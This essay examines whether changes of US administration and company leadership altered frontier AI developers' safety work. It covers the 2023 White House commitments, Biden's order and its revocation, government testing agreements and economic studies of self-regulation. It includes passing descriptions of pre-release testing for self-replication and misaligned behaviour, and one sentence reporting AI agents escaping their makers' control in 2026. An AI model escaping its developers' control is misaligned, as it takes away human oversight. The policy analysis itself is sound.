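# Whether changes of political and company leadership shift AI developers' safety priorities

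## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. In 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. A leadership change is a change in who holds power over a government, a government body or an AI company, including the company's board and head of safety. Such a change could greatly alter what the companies do to keep their models from causing serious harm without anyone breaking a rule, because much of that work rests on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges them to keep. There is about three years of evidence on whether leadership changes have shifted the companies' safety priorities.

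The American case shows why the answer is not obvious. In 2023 the White House under President Joe Biden collected safety promises from the leading companies, and that October Biden signed an executive order on AI. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can revoke it without Congress. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which also revoked 77 other Biden-era actions. This was a policy reversal, meaning the withdrawal or replacement of a government's earlier rule or stated priority. The companies' promises did not end with the order. Anthropic still listed them among its commitments on 28 August 2025, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*,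 note that the revocation did not undo them. Before Trump took office, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told FedScoop that he would not honour the commitments in full and that "compliance and safety will be deprioritized". The survival of the text does not settle whether she was wrong, because a company can leave a promise on its website and do very little to keep it.

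### What the safety work consists of

The most familiar part is pre-release testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. Testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model, a practice called red teaming. The 2023 promises, reproduced in full in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, indicate what testers look for, such as help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, skill at breaking into computer systems, and the ability of a model to copy itself. Companies do some of this testing themselves and give some to outsiders. Anthropic has worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the research group METR, and a unit of the US Commerce Department that evaluates AI models. That unit (here called the US testing centre) was the AI Safety Institute, or AISI, until June 2025, then CAISI, and has been CAISSI since autumn 2026. According to *CAISI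 Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure what a model can do with fewer restrictions or none. By the time of the release, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

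Security is a separate job. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Companies therefore restrict which employees can access the weights and watch for insiders who might leak them.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It requires the company to add protections matched to the risk when a model reaches certain thresholds of ability. Anthropic's account of its practices, updated in July 2026, lists thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems (those that don't behave as their developers intend) in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research, including AI research.

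Companies also give staff and computing power to safety research, such as work on how a model arrives at its decisions, but outsiders can seldom see how much. The same chips could train the next model or serve paying customers, so a new chief executive could cut this budget without changing any published policy.

Finally, a company can delay a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back a model called Astra 6.1 because it had fallen short of safety standards in internal testing (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, 2026). A delay is public and costs the company money immediately, so it is unusually good evidence of what the company puts first.

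### Who can cancel what, and how fast

The instrument behind this work partly determines how much of it a new leader can undo. The table lists these instruments roughly from least to most durable.

| Instrument | Who can cancel it | How fast | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company promise | The company's chief executive or board | The same day | The 2023 promises; safety frameworks |
| Agreement with a government body | Either side | As soon as one side stops cooperating | The 2024 testing agreements |
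| Executive order | The sitting president; Congress or a court can also void it | The same day | Biden's AI order |
| Statute | The legislature that passed it, or a court; for a state law, also Congress | Usually months or years | California's SB 53 |

Of these, a company promise is the weakest constraint on the company's own leaders, because they can rewrite it when they like. Wang and colleagues stress that voluntary measures carry no penalty for breaking them and often no means of checking compliance. A new president, though, cannot revoke the promise, because it does not belong to the government. The 2023 text did not depend on Biden's order either, since the companies said they intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. A president can still weaken the regulatory threat, which is a company's expectation that poor conduct will bring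 binding rules. If that expectation was why a company kept its promise, the company may gradually stop keeping it without announcing the change.

Agreements with a government body need two willing parties. On 29 August 2024, the testing centre announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to their major new models (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety*, 2024). Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the agreements as not legally binding, so neither side could go to court if the other withdrew. Neither side withdrew under Trump. According to the 2026 NIST release, the centre and the companies renegotiated the agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A new leader can change the terms of an agreement without cancelling it,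 and outsiders will notice that less readily than a cancellation.

Executive orders have the force of law while they are in effect, but a president can revoke one by signing another. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a labour rule that changed under four presidents. George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors in 1992 to tell workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush restored the rule in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. A revocation can take effect before it is published in the official gazette, but its effects can take longer because agencies have usually already acted on the old order. In his revocation, Trump therefore also told White House officials to review what agencies had done under the cancelled orders and to rescind, replace or amend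 it where appropriate.

Statutes are slower to undo. To repeal a federal one, both houses of Congress must vote and the president must sign, unless Congress overrides a veto. A president cannot revoke a state law by executive order, though Congress can displace it with a federal law. Anthropic, for example, has published two frameworks side by side since December 2025. The Frontier Compliance Framework exists to satisfy SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy is what the company calls its voluntary policy. A new chief executive could abandon the voluntary policy but could change the compliance framework only within what the law allows.

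The ranking leaves out direct government pressure on a company, which can work without cancelling anything. The strongest example is the supply-chain risk designation, a US government finding that restricts a supplier's part in defence work. The Pentagon applied it to Anthropic in early 2026, and Anthropic went to court over it. According to legal analysis cited in *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, this was a questionable use of a measure meant for foreign adversaries.

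### Words, documents and conduct

"Safety priorities" can mean what leaders say, what documents promise, or what companies do, and these can move in different directions within a couple of days. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that on the morning of 29 September 2026 Trump promised that the government would not limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails". Later that day he announced an accord in which the largest developers promised internal controls, internal risk reviews, external audits and oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. OpenAI had held back Astra 6.1 the day before. The speech alone suggests that safety was becoming less of a priority, and the accord alone suggests the opposite. Only the delayed release shows what a company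 did, and the accord's terms did not compel it because the delay came first.

There is a similar gap between the testing centre's name and its work. The administration dropped the word "safety" from the name in 2025, a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot, but the centre continued to test unreleased models.

Conduct should weigh most, but it is the hardest of the three to observe. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators of whether they had kept their 2023 promises, and found public evidence of compliance for 53% of the indicators on average. They counted a missing disclosure as a failure, so a company that did the work in private would score too low. Their evidence stops at the end of 2024, while Biden was still president. The gap between what companies promised and what they could be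 shown to have done was already wide before Trump returned, so a low score in 2025 or 2026 would not by itself show that he had widened it.

### Four tests of cause

A new leader cannot have caused a change in conduct that began before anyone expected them to take over. But their influence may begin before they take office, because people act on what they expect. Trump pledged during the campaign to rescind Biden's order. ABC News' *The outlook is uncertain for AI regulations* reported in November 2024, two months before the inauguration, that the Federal Communications Commission had already stopped work on AI rules, following long-standing practice for a change of administration. For the American cases, the relevant period arguably starts with the election.

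**The reasons that companies and officials give** for a change are useful evidence when they name the cause, and stronger evidence when the admission is awkward. Denials are weaker evidence, because a company that had yielded to political pressure would also have reason to deny it. All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments* records that AI companies, including OpenAI, have denied that changes in their policies were a response to such pressure. Often no reason is given. The Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that when the testing centre's director resigned in 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed the departure without explaining it.

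Comparing developers whose leaders changed with those whose leaders did not is the strongest test for companies and the hardest to apply to presidents. If OpenAI loosened a policy after a leadership change, and Anthropic loosened a similar one at about the same time without changing its chief executive, the leadership change is probably not the main reason for OpenAI's decision. But every American developer got the same new president on the same day, so there is no unaffected American company to compare them with. Britain is only a partial substitute, since its own government changed in July 2024. A comparison over time helps more. The Financial Express describes an administration that began with light oversight of AI and later took a more active part in it. The president was the same in both periods, so his arrival alone cannot explain both approaches.

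Competition, revenue, new model abilities and incidents can each change a company's conduct without a change of leader, but they leave different evidence. If revenue is the cause, promises should weaken as the commercial stakes rise, including at companies with stable leadership; *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* makes roughly this argument about Anthropic and its rivals. If competition is the cause, a company should loosen a rule soon after a rival releases something stronger. New abilities and incidents may well push companies toward caution. In September 2026, several chief executives called for a slower pace or more time for safety measures after reports of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaping their makers' control.

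Few episodes will pass all four tests cleanly, and there are too few episodes overall for statistical analysis. A reasonable standard is that a leader caused a shift if conduct changed after the leader arrived or was expected to arrive, and if rival causes would not have produced much the same result. If only statements changed, the finding should be limited to a change in statements.

### Timeline

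- **17 November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, and agrees four days later to take him back, as the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 recounts in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026).
- **May 2024:** AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- **4 July 2024:** Labour wins Britain's general election and replaces a Conservative government.
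- **29 August 2024:** The US testing centre announces its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **5 November 2024:** Trump wins the US presidential election.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump takes office and revokes Biden's AI order.
- **February 2025:** Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- **March 2025:** News breaks that Anthropic has taken the 2023 promises off its website; the company says it remains committed to them.
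- **June 2025:** The US testing centre becomes CAISI.
- **29 September 2025:** California's governor signs SB 53.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, another state law on frontier AI.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic revises its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **Early 2026:** The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- **April 2026:** The testing centre's new director loses the job within days, and Chris Fall takes over.
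- **June 2026:** The Commerce Department temporarily imposes export restrictions that affect Anthropic.
- **About July 2026:** Fall resigns after three months.
- **August 2026:** Members of Congress begin asking why the centre has stopped publishing its test reports, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).
- **28 September 2026:** OpenAI holds back Astra 6.1.
- **29 September 2026:** Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies announce their voluntary accord.
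- **12 October 2026:** News emerges of a plan to move three senior officials of the testing centre to the White House, in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).
- **3 November 2026:** Americans elect a new Congress, which sits from January 2027.

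## How a new leader's priorities can reach an AI company

Because a president does not run any AI company, new government priorities affect a company only through something it responds to, such as a legal duty, the prospect of a law, a government testing body or a contract. A new chief executive works through budgets, authority and staff. These mechanisms tend to leave different evidence, which helps to tell them apart.

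### Six mechanisms

A new leader can influence an AI company most directly by removing a legal duty. When a president revokes an order, as Trump did with Biden's AI order, the responsible agency stops asking companies for the reports or tests it required, and each company has to decide whether to keep funding that work. Only work that a company did because of the duty is at risk, so revocation matters little where the law required no more than companies were already doing.

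Much safety work has never been legally required, and a leader can influence it by changing how likely regulation seems. If the president opposes new rules, a company's lobbyists may report that a law has become unlikely, and executives who defended the testing budget as a way to satisfy legislators then lose their best argument. A president's support for regulation can have the opposite effect, as may have happened when the White House turned toward oversight in 2026. The president's position is public, so the effect should appear across the industry.

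Companies also work with government bodies that test their models. A new leader may cut such a body's staff, replace its director or put it under closer political control. The body then has fewer people who can examine a model before release, and its results come late or add little to what the company's own testers found. The company shares less with it or stops waiting for its results. The US testing centre, which lost two directors in 2026, is the place to check whether this happens.

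A government that buys AI can reward or punish a supplier without changing any rule. Officials can write what they want a model to do into a contract, or threaten to exclude a supplier that refuses. If a company's safety policy conflicts with those demands, its executives must choose between the policy and the revenue, as Anthropic's did in its dispute with the Pentagon. A government could also use its purchases to demand more testing.

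A change of company leadership affects safety work more directly than a change of political leadership. A board appoints a new chief executive, who moves computing power and staff between teams and decides who has the authority to delay a release. If the head of safety loses the authority to stop a release and can only advise against it, releases will probably be delayed less often. OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023 is the best-known dispute over who holds this power. The effects of a new chief executive should appear at that company rather than at its rivals too.

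Safety researchers may also resign because they lose confidence in the new leadership, and colleagues may follow. Several senior safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024. Those who remain may not know why a test was designed as it was, and may lack the standing to object at a release meeting. The next model can then get weaker testing without anyone having decided to weaken it. Departures are hard to interpret as evidence, because people may leave in response to a change in priorities that has already happened.

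### When a voluntary programme survives

Economists have studied the regulatory threat more than the other mechanisms, and an illustrative example with invented numbers shows its logic. Suppose a testing programme costs a company an amount *c*, and a strict law would cost it *L*. The programme lowers the chance of that law by *p*, because legislators who see companies testing their own models feel less need to act. The programme also has a value *b* to customers and staff. A company that looks only at its own costs and benefits keeps the programme if

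*c* < *pL* + *b*.

Let *c* = 30, *L* = 100 and *b* = 10. If the chance of a law is 60% without the programme and 20% with it, then *p* = 0.4. The right-hand side is 50, which is more than *c*, so the company keeps the programme. Then a president who opposes regulation takes office, and the chances fall to 12% without the programme and 2% with it. Now *p* = 0.1 and the right-hand side is 20, so the company drops the programme, even though the models are just as dangerous and the testing costs the same.

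| | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| *b* = 10 | 50: kept | 20: dropped |
| *b* = 25 | 65: kept | 35: kept |

With *b* = 25, the company keeps the programme under both presidents. The break-even value of *p* is (*c* − *b*)/*L*, which falls from 0.2 when *b* is 10 to 0.05 when *b* is 25. A company whose customers and staff care a lot about testing is therefore much less sensitive to elections.

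*p* is the amount by which the programme lowers the chance of a law, not the chance itself, so it is also small when a law is almost certain to pass anyway. If legislators are 98% likely to act without the programme and 93% likely to act with it, *p* is 0.05, the right-hand side is 15 (with *b* = 10), and the company has no reason to pay for the programme. Voluntary effort should therefore be greatest when a law is possible but avoidable. A leader who makes a possible law certain could even reduce voluntary work until the law takes effect. The company might still continue the programme, though, because it could make the coming law milder and because stopping tests that the law will soon require would save little.

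The other mechanisms change *b* or *c* in the same inequality. A capable government testing body lowers *c*, because it does some of the testing, and raises *b*, because its involvement reassures customers. A government customer that dislikes the programme can make *b* negative. If it would withhold business worth 25, *b* falls from 10 to −15, and the company drops the programme even at *p* = 0.4, since 40 − 15 is only 25. A new chief executive may value *b* differently. When experienced testers leave, *c* rises, because the company has to train replacements.

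### Toxic emissions and drug prices

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000) develops a fuller version of this theory and tests it on American factories. In its model, firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. Because lobbying takes time and money, firms can keep consumers out of politics by cutting somewhat less than a law would have required. Firms cut nothing if organising takes so much time and money that consumers pose no threat. They may also cut nothing if it takes very little, because satisfying consumers may then cost firms more than fighting them. The paper suggests that in states with very strong conservation lobbies, such as California, firms might abandon self-regulation because they regard a law as inevitable.

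Their data covered 17 toxic chemicals from 1987 to 1992. Emissions fell by 40% even though the chemicals were unregulated. They measured the threat of regulation in each state by the combined membership of two conservation groups per thousand residents. Because pollution might itself affect membership, they first predicted membership from factors such as education and voting, then related the predictions to emissions per dollar of goods shipped. The typical state had a little over two members per thousand residents, and one extra member per thousand was associated with emissions about 5% below the national average. But emissions also fell each year by about 9% of that average, whatever the membership, so differences in threat between states account for only a small part of the decline. They think a new federal duty to publish emissions data may have raised the threat nearly everywhere, but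 they could not test this because they had no data from before 1987.

This modestly supports the theory. A state with many conservationists probably also has choosier customers and employees, so the study cannot cleanly separate *pL* from *b*. It also examined only how the threat affects conduct, not whether a new president or governor changes the threat.

*Coordinating on Lower Prices* (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006) comes closer to that question. It studies American drug companies in the early 1990s, when Bill Clinton campaigned on health care reform and won the presidency. Merck had pledged in 1990 to raise prices no faster than inflation, and no other major drug company joined it. By March 1993, two months after Clinton took office, nine companies had made the pledge, and twelve more did so during the year. The trade association asked the Justice Department for permission to enforce a common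 limit, because doing so without permission risked breaking competition law. The department refused. Even so, of the 162 list prices in the paper's data that changed in the six months to October 1993, 82 rose by almost exactly 4.2%. Firms that sold more of their drugs to the elderly, and so were more exposed to government price controls, were more likely to choose that figure.

No law required any of this, and Clinton's bill failed in 1994. The researchers had data on the prices buyers actually paid only for antibiotics, and those prices showed much weaker signs of coordination. One explanation they offer is that companies managed their published prices because politicians could see them.

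Companies may restrain themselves voluntarily to avoid a law, or to get fewer inspections from the regulator, a motive that Innes and Sam (2008) discuss. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may use voluntary agreements as weak tools when political opposition rules out stronger ones. A public promise therefore does not prove that there was a threat of legislation. Companies that signed agreements of this kind would have had little to fear from breaking them even before a new government arrived.

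### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers the best evidence on what happens when companies make promises and nobody can punish those that break them. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 the American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme with six codes covering more than 100 management practices. Members had to adopt the codes, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

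*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with what one would expect from the plant's size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the industry's self-regulation programme. In a simple comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members after joining. The difference was no longer statistically significant after allowing for fixed differences between firms, so it is safer to conclude that membership did not help than that it did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members would have seen falling pollution and might well have credited the programme.

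A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimated that membership in the self-regulation programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, at a time when pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year. It used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that firms choose whether to join. The same two economists found in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that membership reduced accidents. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion harms the firm's own plant and workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on others. If so, a company's promises should be more reliable where a failure would hurt the company itself.

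In the wider literature, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list some studies that found voluntary programmes quite effective and others that found them useless or worse. King's later summary, Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, says that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on either pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The standard example of success is the American nuclear industry, whose self-regulatory body covered only a small number of companies and had a powerful regulator behind it. According to King and Lenox, the body twice gave the regulator its assessment of a company, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

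### Elections that changed no law

Comparing companies before and after an election can mislead, because the voters and the economy may have changed too. Close elections reduce this problem. When a candidate wins by a handful of votes, the result is nearly random, so districts where a party narrowly won should otherwise be similar to districts where it narrowly lost.

*Smokestacks and the Swamp* (Bisetti, Lewellen and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to elections for the US House of Representatives. Factories emitted about 20% more toxic pollution when a Republican had narrowly won the district than when a Democrat had, although federal law was the same in both and production did not differ. Weaker enforcement probably explains the difference. Where a Democrat had narrowly won, plants that received inspections got about 20% more of them, and informal actions such as warning letters rose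 by 46%. The paper found little change in fines after accounting for the extra inspections. House members have no authority over inspectors, so the paper infers that they or their staff pressure the regulators. Firms also moved some pollution to plants in Republican districts. The abstract of a revised version, published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2026, reports the same pattern.

A second study of this type had the opposite result. In *Political 'Colour' and Firm Behaviour*, Di Maria, Lazarova and Lange (2024) studied power plants' spending on water pollution under governors elected in close races, using data from 1985 to 2015. Plants spent about a fifth as much under a narrowly elected Democrat as under a narrowly elected Republican. The sums were small, around $100,000 a year for firms with revenues in the billions. They found no difference in inspections, and the result held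 in states where the governor had no part in enforcing the rules. They suggest that each plant's best choice depends on what other plants do, and that an election gives all of them a common signal to act on. In both studies, firms responded to who had won even though the law stayed the same, but the direction of the response did not follow simply from the winner's party.

Climate policy offers some evidence about changes of president, which allow no comparison of this kind. Elon University's *New research explores how U.S. corporate climate change plans shifted* reports that after Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, carbon-intensive American firms increased their investment in cutting emissions by more than similar European firms did. It points to public attention, measured by Google searches, as a strong motive. In this case, the *b* in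 the inequality kept a programme going after the government withdrew its support.

What companies say seems to change more easily. In early 2025 S&P Global reported that companies were keeping their climate targets but talking about them less. In the second quarter of 2021, 400 large American companies mentioned climate and related topics more than 1,100 times on calls with investors. By the last quarter of 2024, that had fallen to 272 mentions by 133 companies. Much of the drop came while Biden was still president, so Trump's return cannot explain all of it. Scientific American found that companies also became less visible on climate under Trump, when Microsoft and several other large companies skipped a climate coalition's lobbying event that they had attended in 2024.

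### How far the evidence carries over to AI

There are far fewer frontier developers than chemical firms, which should strengthen the threat of regulation because each company can see that its own conduct affects whether legislators act. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, firms that cannot coordinate are tempted to rely on others' restraint to prevent a law, and a small group can agree more easily. But the comparison with the nuclear industry is too favorable to AI developers. Regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, whereas AI developers compete hard and can lose their lead by spending time on testing. One careless company can also prompt a law that affects them all, so each gains less from being careful.

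The speed of change in AI reduces a company's incentive to keep a voluntary safety programme in two ways. First, the programme is easier to reverse than many environmental measures. A factory that installs cleaner equipment keeps it after the next election. Maxwell and colleagues assume that voluntary cuts are binding in this way, and note that they would otherwise have no strategic effect. An AI company can end a testing programme before its next release, so legislators have less reason to accept the programme as a substitute for a law, and *p* is smaller from the start. Second, the threat of a law is weaker when the law is further away. Suppose a law would arrive in three years, and the company discounts future costs by 30% a year because it expects the market to have changed completely by then. A cost of 100 is then worth about 46 today. With *p* = 0.4 and *b* = 10, the right-hand side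 falls from 50 to about 28, and the company drops a programme that it would have kept if the law were near.

Theories that assume companies weigh costs against benefits work less well when founders have strong views. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) allows that the owners of tightly held private firms may accept lower returns for the sake of the public. Founders still lead several of the largest AI developers, and some have more control than an ordinary chief executive would. Depending on how seriously they take the risks, they can keep a safety programme that costs the company more than it gains or cancel one that pays for itself. Changes in government therefore predict AI companies' behaviour less well than they predicted chemical firms', and changes inside the company matter more.

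The comparison with the chemical industry is weakest on what outsiders can see. King and Lenox could check Responsible Care because American law required plants to report their emissions, and they warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. A customer who uses an AI model can judge whether it writes good code, but not whether the company properly tested its ability to help with biological weapons. Careful and careless companies can therefore publish similar frameworks and get similar credit for them, which keeps *b* low for the work that customers cannot inspect. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs informed outsiders who can examine individual firms and expose or punish the bad ones. For frontier AI, government testing bodies are among the few outsiders with access to unreleased models, so a leader who weakens one of them also makes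 it harder for others to notice what the companies do next.

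## The 2023 White House commitments after Biden's order was revoked

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, but the commitments that companies had made to the White House in 2023 remained in place. How the companies treated those commitments afterwards is the best evidence of Trump's effect on their safety priorities.

### The eight promises

Seven companies made the promises in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Musk's xAI never publicly joined, and FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* could not establish whether the White House had asked it to. In the original text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies undertook to:

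1. test models for dangerous abilities and social harms, using both their own staff and outside experts;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. give users a way to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what each major new model can do, where it fails and how it performed in safety tests;
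7. do research on social risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where the July commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any already on the market. A company that trailed the leaders could therefore keep releasing models without the promise to test applying to any of them. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for the September group, instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. It also asked companies to look for a given danger only where it was relevant to the model's abilities and use.

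The companies meant the commitments to last until similar regulations took effect. According to All Global News, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, later pointed out that the wording contains no end date and no reference to who is president. The wording also leaves unclear whether a state law would count, which became a practical question once California passed SB 53.

### What Biden's order required of developers

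Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, mostly gave instructions to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also led to requirements for developers (Federal Register, 2023). It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public safety. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, who held the model weights and how they were protected, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Until NIST wrote guidance for such tests, companies had to report the results of any they had already run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws and self-replication.

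The duty applied at first to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times what outsiders estimated for GPT-4. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the government could learn of a site able to train a reportable model before anyone had trained one there.

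Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so Biden needed an existing one. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) explains that he relied mainly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, criticised this use of the law. The Commerce Department began with a compulsory survey of developers. Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) describes the permanent rule that the department proposed on 9 September 2024, which would have required quarterly reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce unit in charge, argued that the government needed the information to ensure that models were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were hard for foreign adversaries to misuse.

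Section 4.2 required companies to report test results, but it set no score that a model had to reach and gave Commerce no power to block a release. Before NIST's guidance, a company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no such results to send. Revoking the order therefore meant that companies no longer had to send their results to the government, which removed a reason to document the tests carefully, but probably few companies lost their reason to test.

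### What ended on 20 January 2025

The Commerce Department had proposed its rule but not finalized it when Trump revoked the order, so no regulation required companies to keep reporting. The Defense Production Act stayed in force, and a president could use it to require reports again. Companies had reported in confidence, so outsiders cannot tell how much information the government stopped receiving.

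| | On 19 January 2025 | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the Commerce Department | Compulsory above the thresholds | No longer compulsory |
| Rule for quarterly reports | Proposal | Lost its basis |
| NIST's guidance for developers | Public and voluntary | Still available, but open to revision |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary | Continued, later on new terms |
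| The eight promises | Voluntary | Unchanged |

Agencies had already finished much of the work Biden's order assigned them. The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidance for developers, and in July 2024 NIST published one guide to the risks of generative AI and another to developing models securely. The US testing centre had also drafted advice on preventing misuse. Following these documents had always been voluntary, so companies' legal position did not change when the order was revoked.

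The companies' statements about their promises in these months point mostly to continuity, although some companies avoided the question. In November 2024, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises under Trump. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent statements that did not answer directly. OpenAI's spokesperson, for example, said the company was committed to working with the new administration as it had with the old one. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and the article includes no reply from the other seven.

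The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, got fuller answers when it wrote to the signatories in December 2024 to ask what they had done. Google replied on 17 January, three days before the inauguration, with an update on each promise. It had helped set up a fund for outside safety research, initially worth $10 million, and had extended its watermarking tool to text and video. Amazon replied on 28 January, eight days after the revocation, that it continued to invest in safety "in line with those commitments", and described tests of its new Nova models for several kinds of threat. These replies mostly cover work from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about later spending, but Amazon still wanted credit for its promises after the White House had stopped asking about them.

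On 7 February, before an AI summit in Paris, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) also reaffirmed the promises the company had made at the earlier summits in Bletchley and Seoul. Those promises were separate from the White House commitments and were made to a wider group of governments, and Trump's revocation did not affect them.

### What Trump put in its place

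Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, on 23 January. It made American dominance in AI the government's aim and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. It also required officials to identify anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way of that aim. The new order called for AI systems "free from ideological bias" but did not mention discrimination, a central concern of Biden's order, as People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) notes.

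The administration argued that Biden's order had burdened companies unnecessarily, putting the country's lead at risk. Some of Trump's allies added that the reporting requirement forced companies to reveal trade secrets. In Paris on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and warned that large companies might ask for safety rules to protect themselves from smaller competitors.

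The complaint about burdens is hard to reconcile with the thresholds, because in early 2025 only a handful of companies could afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. It is more persuasive as a worry about the future, because Biden had told the commerce secretary to update the thresholds as needed. A later secretary could have extended the duty to much smaller developers without approval from Congress.

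The action plan, published in July 2025, kept more of the earlier approach than the speeches had suggested. The testing centre was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The plan also supported research on how models reach their decisions and how to control them, and called for tighter screening of synthetic DNA orders and government help in protecting AI companies from hackers and disloyal insiders. But it did not restore compulsory reporting. It recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding, and that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main guide to AI risk.

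The promises to test for weapons risks, share information with the government and protect model weights therefore still matched what the White House wanted, but the promise to study discrimination no longer did. If companies were following the new president, their work on discrimination should have weakened first. A 2026 order from Trump moved closer to Biden's. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the tasks in the 2026 order resemble those in the order Trump had revoked.

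### How well the companies had kept their promises

The scorecard by Wang and colleagues is not evidence about Trump's presidency, although it appeared in August 2025, seven months into his term. Its 30 yes-or-no indicators come word for word from the commitments. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using only each company's own publications. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their colleagues.

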